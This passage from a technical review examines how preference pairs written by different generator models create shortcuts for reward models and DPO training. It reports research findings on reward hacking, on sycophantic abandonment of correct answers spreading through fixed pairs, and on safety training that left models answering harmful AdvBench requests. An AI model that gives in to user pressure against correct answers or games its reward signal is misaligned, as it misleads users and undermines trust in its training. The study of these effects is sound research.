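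The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 agreed fairly well with people on most of the generators examined in detail. With GPT-4o mini as the reference, the mismatch between the reward model and people was 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.09 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.16 for Gemma 2 9B, but 0.64 for Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Gemma 2 9B with additional training on preference data. The reward model overrated this version, so it must have given it an average win probability of at least 64% against GPT-4o mini, whatever the exact Elo scores were.

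The reward model's confidence can cause part of a mismatch. If 70% of people prefer one model's answer on every prompt, and the reward model is always nearly certain that this answer is better, the mismatch is 0.43 even though the reward model agrees with the majority every time. But confidence can't explain why some reward models gave the SimPO version higher average scores than models with much better Elo scores.

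The reward models may have been responding to a style that several preference-optimized models share, rather than to this generator in particular. Zhu and colleagues found that the overrated generators had all gone through preference optimization, which trains a model to write text that annotators or reward models rate highly. A bias towards that shared style would still lead a reward model to prefer text for reasons other than its quality.

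Zhu and colleagues then corrected the bias by adding a constant to the scores of the SimPO version's responses. They chose the constant so that the SimPO version's average win probability against GPT-4o mini matched the Elo scores. They used the adjusted scores to relabel pairs for 20,000 prompts and trained the reward model further on the new labels. Its accuracy on the chat part of RM-Bench, a test in which the two responses differ subtly in content and vary in style, rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Further training on labels from the unadjusted scores raised it only to 68.9%.

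The improvement is evidence that better answers don't fully explain the high scores and that they were at least partly an error. The corrected reward model also agreed more closely with people about two generators that weren't part of the correction. Four other reward models gained less, and the one with the lowest mismatch, 0.16, gained almost nothing.

The relabelled data may introduce a new shortcut, in which a reward model learns to penalise emojis instead of rewarding them. With the original labels, emojis occurred 2.38 times as often in chosen responses as in rejected ones. After the correction, which gave the SimPO version fewer wins, the ratio was 0.61. A single constant also ignores differences between types of prompt. The mismatch was 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning but 0.89 for factual questions, and using a separate constant for each type raised the average RM-Bench accuracy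 from 71.4% to 72.3%.

### How strong is the effect?

The correlations that Fein and colleagues found seem tiny beside the results for PRISM and EmoPrefer, but part of the difference comes from the scale. If rewards and $\Delta s_m$ both roughly follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of $\rho$ means that the response more typical of model $m$ gets the higher reward in this share of random pairs:

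$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\Big(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\Big).$$

The share is 53% for a correlation of 0.1 and 57% to 64% for correlations of 0.2 to 0.4. These preferences for or against some models' styles are noticeable but much weaker than the one in EmoPrefer. The text-only judge there chose the generator with the better record in more than 85% of all pairs, by a rough calculation from its two scores.

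The remaining difference is partly due to the measure, which is indirect and leaves out OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The studies also tested reward models under different conditions. Verhoeven and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used responses from the same generators that had written the training data, so whatever the reward models had learned about each generator's record still applied. Fein and colleagues tested finished reward models on responses from 24 generators, some of which may not have been in their training data. Broad, carefully selected preference data should also weaken the shortcut, as pooling does in theory.

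The three results are therefore compatible. A reward model can rely strongly on generator identity if it trains on a narrow dataset with a few recognisable generators, and moderately or weakly if it trains on varied data. The PRISM and EmoPrefer results are upper estimates, because neither study could fully separate a generator's style from the quality of its answers.

The average error can also be small when the error for one generator is large. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the mismatch was low for most generators and very high for the SimPO version. The largest error may matter more than the average when a language model trains against the reward model, because training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest.

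### Tests for any preference dataset

Together, these studies suggest four tests that anyone with a preference dataset and the names of its generators can run. The identity-only baseline takes the least compute because it needs no reward model. It should account for the subject of the prompt, because the mismatch that Zhu and colleagues measured varied widely between types of question.

Measuring accuracy separately on upsets can reveal poor performance that overall accuracy hides. In the earlier example with three generators, the identity-only baseline was 71.7%, so 28.3% of the pairs were upsets. A reward model with 75% overall accuracy might be right on 75% of both the upsets and the other pairs, or on 95% of the other pairs and only 24% of the upsets. To rule out annotators' mistakes, several people should relabel the upsets, and the test should include only the pairs where they agree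 that the usually weaker generator did better.

A third test is to measure a reward model's accuracy on pairs in which both responses come from the same generator. EmoPrefer and UltraFeedback contain no such pairs, so researchers would have to collect new responses and labels. Lower accuracy on same-generator pairs suggests reliance on identity only if they are otherwise as easy to judge as pairs from different generators. Researchers should therefore compare pairs from the same turn of a conversation and with similar gaps between the ratings, or check how often a second annotator agrees with the first on each kind of pair.

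The last test is to remove one generator from the training data and see how the reward model scores that generator's responses. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend keeping some generators out of training, but they divided their own data by user, so the same 21 generators wrote the training and test responses. A reward model that relies on identity and was trained on ChatGPT's responses but not Grok's might score Grok's responses as if ChatGPT had written them, because the two write alike. The test is most informative when the missing generator writes like one of the others but is clearly better or worse, because scores based on style would then differ from scores based on quality.

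## What happens to models trained on pairs from different generators

DPO trains a language model directly on preference pairs, so a generator cue in the pairs can change how the model writes and behaves. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. In some experiments, fixed-pair data worked as well as pooled data that cost far more to produce. In others, it left the trained model no better or made it more willing to answer harmful requests.

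### The case for pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* holds that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses (the delta) even if neither is better than what it already writes. But supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses, usually makes the model worse if those responses are worse than its own.

In the paper's simplest experiment, Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. But DPO on pairs in which an answer with three sections was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three sections, it hardly changed. These results support the hypothesis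 and show how far DPO can exaggerate a small difference in style.

The main test started with the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B. Its developers had improved that version using responses from much larger models and GPT-4o ratings that cost about $10,000. The new data kept the same prompts, but Qwen2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. Training on these pairs raised the average score on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data, even though Qwen2.5 3B scored only 57.5. When the 1.5B model, which scored 45.8, wrote the chosen responses and an even smaller model wrote the rejected ones, the score still rose to 59.3.

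The researchers also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models. Results generally improved as the quality gap between the paired responses grew to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and changed little beyond that. The trained model got worse when the 72B model's responses were preferred over those of the 32B or the 14B. In both cases, even the rejected responses were much better than the trained model's own, so DPO may have made good answers less likely.

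### Why it can work, and what could break it

A proof for logistic regression shows how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Each model is a list of coefficients $\theta$ that sorts inputs into two classes, and $\theta^*$ is the list that makes no mistakes. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, the model's accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$. Training the student $\theta_0$ to prefer the labels of the stronger teacher $\theta_c$ to those of the weaker teacher $\theta_r$ moves it, on average, to

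$$\theta_0 + s\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}\right),$$

where $s$ grows as training goes on. Errors that the teachers share cancel out.

For example, a student of length 1 whose cosine with the correct direction is 0.8 is right 79.5% of the time, while teachers with cosines of 0.6 and 0.4 are right 70.5% and 63.1% of the time. The difference between the teachers contains 0.2 in the correct direction. If it also contains 0.2 in a direction unrelated to the student's mistakes, the student's accuracy rises to 82.8%, then falls towards 75% if training continues.

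If the other 0.2 points in the same direction as the student's own mistakes, accuracy falls from the first step. The proof therefore requires the useful part of the difference to outweigh any such overlap. In models with many dimensions, this holds for most teachers chosen at random, because their errors are mostly unrelated to the student's. But the habits of real language models aren't random. If the student already writes answers that are too long, and the stronger teacher is wordier than the weaker one, the pairs will train the student to write even longer answers.

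### The method in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes fixed pairs built from 200,000 prompts to train the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. By that stage, training the model further to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses made it worse, but DPO on the pairs raised the 7B version's score from 67.8 to 75.1 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, and from 69.6 to 74.6 on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. The 7B version lost two points each on another mathematics test and a test of following instructions.

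The developers had to stop training early, as the logistic regression example suggests. For the version that answers without reasoning first, they combined fixed pairs with pairs drawn from a large pool of models and judged by GPT-4.1, and they report that each kind of data added something the other lacked. They also removed chosen responses that mentioned another AI developer, but not rejected ones. This use of a generator cue is harmless because it can teach the model not to claim that another company made it.

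Most of these benchmarks measure whether the model can solve a task. They say little about what other habits it acquired from Qwen3 32B.

### What fixed pairs teach

The labels in fixed-pair data determine what the best possible score looks like. Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the generator of the chosen responses writes $y$, and $p_R(y)$ the same for the generator of the rejected ones, both for a given prompt. If someone sees two responses without labels, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

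$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score $r(y) = \log\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$. An ideal classifier would use the same quantity to decide which of the two generators wrote a text. Perfect preference learning on fixed-pair data is therefore the same task as perfect attribution. An answer's quality affects its score only because the stronger generator is more likely to write good answers.

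With DPO's definition of the score, the fully trained model would be

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the chosen generator is 1.5 times as likely as the rejected one to write a response, then at $\beta = 0.1$ that response would become about 58 times as likely relative to one that both write equally often. Real training stops long before this point, but the formula helps explain why a student can surpass both its teachers and can also exaggerate their differences in style.

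Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that the harmful habit of giving up a correct answer because the user objects can spread in this way. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study first answered correctly, and followed each answer with one of eleven objections, such as "Are you sure?". The 7B version of Olmo 3 that answers without first reasoning gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

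Most of the increase came from the fixed pairs. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training only on their pairs made a model give in 35% of the time, while training on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered the rate to 0.6%. The GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half the increase that the full data did.

Blank and colleagues also trained 15 models on fixed pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Training models to imitate only the chosen responses had a much weaker effect, so the contrast between the two generators matters.

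The pairs contain almost no examples of a model giving in to the user. Only 4% are conversations with several turns, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. When exactly one response endorsed a user's false claim, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs whose effect on the model's internal activations most resembled the change in behaviour, but the model still gave in about as often.

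This is strong evidence that fixed pairs can pass on a generator's habits through text that doesn't show them. It is less clear how this happens. Larger models tend to be both more capable and quicker to give in, so a student may become more agreeable as part of becoming more like a large model in general. The students all had seven or eight billion parameters, and the test covered only one kind of question.

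### Safety training with responses from other models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (*More is Less*, 2025) compared seven ways of building preference pairs for six models with seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model first went through supervised fine-tuning, half of it on safety data, and then DPO on pairs for 10,000 prompts.

In three of the methods, the rejected response always came from the model being trained. The chosen response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or an existing safety dataset in which people had preferred it. Two other methods collected responses from a pool of six or eleven models and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. The sixth used the safety dataset's original pairs, with human labels. In the seventh, the model being trained wrote several responses and the reward model ranked them, so both responses in each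 pair came from the same model.

For the safety test, each trained model received 100 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench, such as one for a script that exploits security holes in software. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The table also shows a cruder measure, which counts an answer as a failure if it contains no phrase from a list of stock refusals.

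| How the pairs were built | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers | Average of six models, harmful answers | Average of six models, no refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response over own | 64% | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-4o over own | 56% | 54% | 77% |
| Larger open model over own | 50% | 55% | 85% |
| Pool of six models, ranked | 26% | 28% | 63% |
| Pool of eleven models, ranked | 30% | 22% | 36% |
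| Original pairs with human labels | 27% | 26% | 74% |
| Own responses, ranked | 16% | 14% | 54% |

The methods barely differed on five general benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged between 0.56 and 0.58 with every method. But Wang and colleagues trained separate models for this comparison, using general prompts instead of safety prompts, so the result doesn't show that the models in the table kept their general abilities while becoming less safe.

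The gap between 56% and 16% for Llama 3.1 8B is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 test prompts, since the standard error of the difference is about six percentage points. Smaller gaps, such as between 16% and 26%, are not clear from any single model's results, although all six models gave harmful answers least often when trained on their own ranked responses.

The order changes on the refusal-phrase measure, where the pool of eleven models does best on average, at 36%, compared with 54% for a model's own responses. This measure is unreliable, because a model can refuse in words that aren't on the list. For one Mistral model trained on the six-model pool, it counted 89% of the answers as failures, while GPT-4o rated only 3% harmful. GPT-4o's scores are more believable, but the disagreement weakens the claim that a model's own responses are always the safest choice. On both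 measures, the three methods that always reject the trained model's own response have the worst averages.

### Was a shortcut to blame?

Wang and colleagues think the models trained on GPT-4o's responses learned superficial differences instead of what makes an answer safe. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps with those pairs, but fell slowly when the model had written both responses. A linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own with almost no overlap, but did much worse at separating chosen from rejected responses when the model had written both.

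These results show that a shortcut was available and that a model could learn little more from the pairs once the loss was near zero. But the loss would also fall quickly if GPT-4o's answers were obviously better, and a classifier could then tell the two sides apart by quality.

Across all models and methods, harmful answers were least common where the classifier had moderate success. Wang and colleagues suggest that very easy pairs encourage shortcuts, while very difficult pairs differ too little in safety. This is plausible, but other differences between the methods could produce the same pattern.

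They then tried to remove possible cues from the pairs with human-preferred responses. The rate of harmful answers was 51% at the start, which matches the result for Llama 2 7B. It became 49% after they matched the average length of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they removed list symbols and stray text such as "User:" that the models had left in their responses, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose two responses GPT-4 had rated equally relevant to the prompt.

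None of the three controls helped, but this is weak evidence about generator cues. With 100 test prompts, a difference of nine points is only slightly larger than its standard error of about seven. Each control also removed only one of several redundant cues. The controls make it unlikely that length, formatting or relevance alone explains the whole effect.

The comparison between GPT-4o's responses and a model's own ranked responses has a more serious weakness, because it changes both who wrote the responses and whether a reward model compares them. When GPT-4o's response is always the preferred one, nobody checks whether the model's own answer was already a good refusal. If it was, DPO makes that refusal less likely.

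The ranked pools keep the reward model and change only the mix of generators. For Llama 3.1 8B, they gave 26% and 30%, compared with 16% for its own responses, so mixing generators may account for about 10 to 14 points of the 40-point gap. The remaining 26 to 30 points come from replacing a fixed winner with a ranked pool, which removes unchecked labels and also lets each generator both win and lose. The paper describes a version in which the reward model ranks GPT-4o's responses together with the model's own. Results for that version would help to separate these effects, but they are missing from the paper's full table of safety results.

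### Fixed pairs on general benchmarks

Curci and colleagues pose the most direct challenge to delta learning. They also proved that when a fixed pair of generators supplies the responses, any difference between the two generators' habits becomes a cue. They took the prompts from the pooled, judged data that the developers of OLMo 2 1B had used for DPO, replaced the responses with those of a fixed pair, and repeated this with five different pairs.

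The pooled data raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points from 38.75. The fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.88 to a gain of 0.67. Pooled data also beat the pair of Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B in every test on six other models. But for a 7B Mistral model, pairing responses by Gemma 2 27B with those of Gemma 2 9B gave a gain of 0.80, compared with 0.52 for the pooled data.

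During training, the models learned to score the chosen response higher more often on fixed pairs than on pooled pairs, a difference of about 27%. But the models trained on fixed pairs improved less on the benchmarks, which Curci and colleagues interpret as reward hacking (raising the score without getting better at the task). A judge's labels may also simply be harder to predict than a fixed rule, so the gap in accuracy alone doesn't show that the cue caused the harm.

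Length can't be the only cue, because training OLMo 2 1B on the OLMo 2 pairs also gave poor results. The chosen response was longer in only 44% to 48% of those pairs, compared with 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs. Other features of style still revealed the generator, since the classifier that used only the formatting of school mathematics answers worked well on at least one OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length.

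A judge also labeled the pooled data, so the data's advantage may come from better labels rather than more generators. To separate the two effects, Curci and colleagues used two datasets that mixed generators without a judge. In one, three large models wrote the chosen responses and four smaller models wrote the rejected ones. The other was the three-tier dataset with nine models. The table shows the average change on seven benchmarks.

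| Model in training | Average of five fixed pairs | Seven generators, no judge | Nine generators, no judge | Pooled data with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Training on pairs from nine generators gave better results than the average fixed pair for three of the four models. On average, it closed a little over a quarter of the gap to the judged data. This fits the theory that variety weakens generator cues, but the nine generators also differed in ability from the earlier ones, so the size of the quality gap changed along with the number of generators. Most of the improvement was on an instruction-following test, and some mathematics and programming scores fell.

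Curci and colleagues also searched lower learning rates for the new responses than for the original pooled data, because high rates badly damaged the models trained on the new responses. This made the test fairer to fixed pairs, but some of the selected models may have changed very little in 1,000 steps. A result close to zero could therefore mean that the model had learned little overall.

Model size or the choice of generators may explain why these results conflict with those for Tülu 3. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the pair that had worked best on Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 3B with Qwen2.5 1.5B, raised OLMo 2 7B's average from 50.0 to 55.0. That model's original pooled data raised it to 54.8. Curci and colleagues tested a smaller model from the same family and used different pairs. Fixed pairs can evidently match pooled data, but a developer can't assume that a particular combination will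 do so without testing it.

### A shortcut made on purpose

An experiment on shopping choices shows more clearly that DPO can create a shortcut. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models to choose the product that better met a customer's request. Every product carried the name of one of two invented shops, such as Kelto and Varnis. The preference label always favoured the better product, and only the share of better products from Kelto varied.

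After training on 5,000 pairs, the models chose between two products that met the request equally well. They chose the target shop about half the time if it had supplied the better product in 50% of the training pairs, 70% to 75% of the time if its share had been 80%, and 25% to 29% of the time if its share had been 20%. Even though every label was correct, the models learned to favor a shop name that had merely accompanied the better product.

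Balanced data could also remove an existing preference. Before training on it, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54% to 63% of pairs of equally good products. Training on data in which Amazon had the better product half the time lowered this to between 50% and 52%. This supports balancing how often each generator's response wins as a remedy, at least for a cue as simple as a name.

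The comparison with language models is limited because a shop's name appears openly in the text, whereas a model must infer a generator's identity from many features. The test products were also equally good, so Song and colleagues didn't test whether the models they trained would choose a worse product from the favoured shop.

### Rival explanations

Generator cues are only one possible reason training on mixed pairs sometimes fails. The trained model may also learn poorly from responses it would rarely write itself, or the labels may be wrong too often.

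| Explanation | What goes wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Generator cues | The model learns one generator's habits instead of what makes its answers better | Letting each generator win and lose |
| Unfamiliar responses | The model learns little from text unlike its own | Using the model's own responses |
| Label noise | A fixed rule marks some better answers as rejected | Having a judge compare the responses |

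Unfamiliar text can't explain the worst safety results. Two of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested used the same human-preferred responses as the chosen side. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 27% of the requests when the rejected side was the dataset's original rejected responses, which also came from other models, and to 64% when it was the model's own responses. The pairs with more of the model's own text therefore gave the worse result. Earlier fine-tuning on safety data had made the human-preferred responses somewhat familiar, but equally so for both methods.

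Other results support the same conclusion. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, the texts stayed equally unfamiliar, but agreement fell sharply instead of rising sharply. In the experiments by Curci and colleagues, outside models also wrote most or all of the responses in the pooled data, and those data still worked better. Mistral was the only model that gained nothing from the nine-generator pool, even though the pool included its own responses. Unfamiliar text may still reduce what a model learns, and it could explain part of the remaining gap between the ranked pools and a model's own ranked responses.

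Label noise mattered little in the Tülu 3 experiment. The rule always preferred the larger model's response, and GPT-4o agreed with it on 80.5% of the pairs. Relabelling with GPT-4o therefore changed nearly a fifth of the labels, but the trained model scored 62.9, compared with 63.4 under the rule. In the shopping experiment, the shortcut appeared even though the labels contained no noise.

Label noise remains a serious possible explanation for the safety results. Always rejecting the model's own response makes the generator a perfect cue to the label, but it also penalizes every good refusal the model had already learned. Comparing the two methods that share the same chosen responses can't separate these effects, because replacing the rejected responses changed both the cue and the noise. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by keeping only the pairs in which a judge agreed that the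 model's own response was less safe, which would have removed most of the noise and left the cue perfect.

The relabelling experiment also counts against the simplest version of the generator-cue explanation, that a perfect cue is always harmful. The generators' names predicted all of the original labels and only 80.5% of them after GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, but the relabelled dataset did not produce a better model. Whether a cue is harmful must therefore depend partly on what the model learns by following it. Learning to write more like Qwen2.5 3B than Qwen2.5 1.5B apparently helped on most benchmarks, while learning to write more like Qwen3 32B than Qwen3 0.6B made Olmo 3 more likely to abandon correct answers.

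A cleaner experiment would compare two datasets of response pairs labelled by the same judge. In the first, a single outside model would write both responses in each pair. In the second, two outside models of similar quality would write one response each. The text would be unfamiliar in both datasets and the labels about equally noisy, but only the second would contain clues to which model wrote each response.
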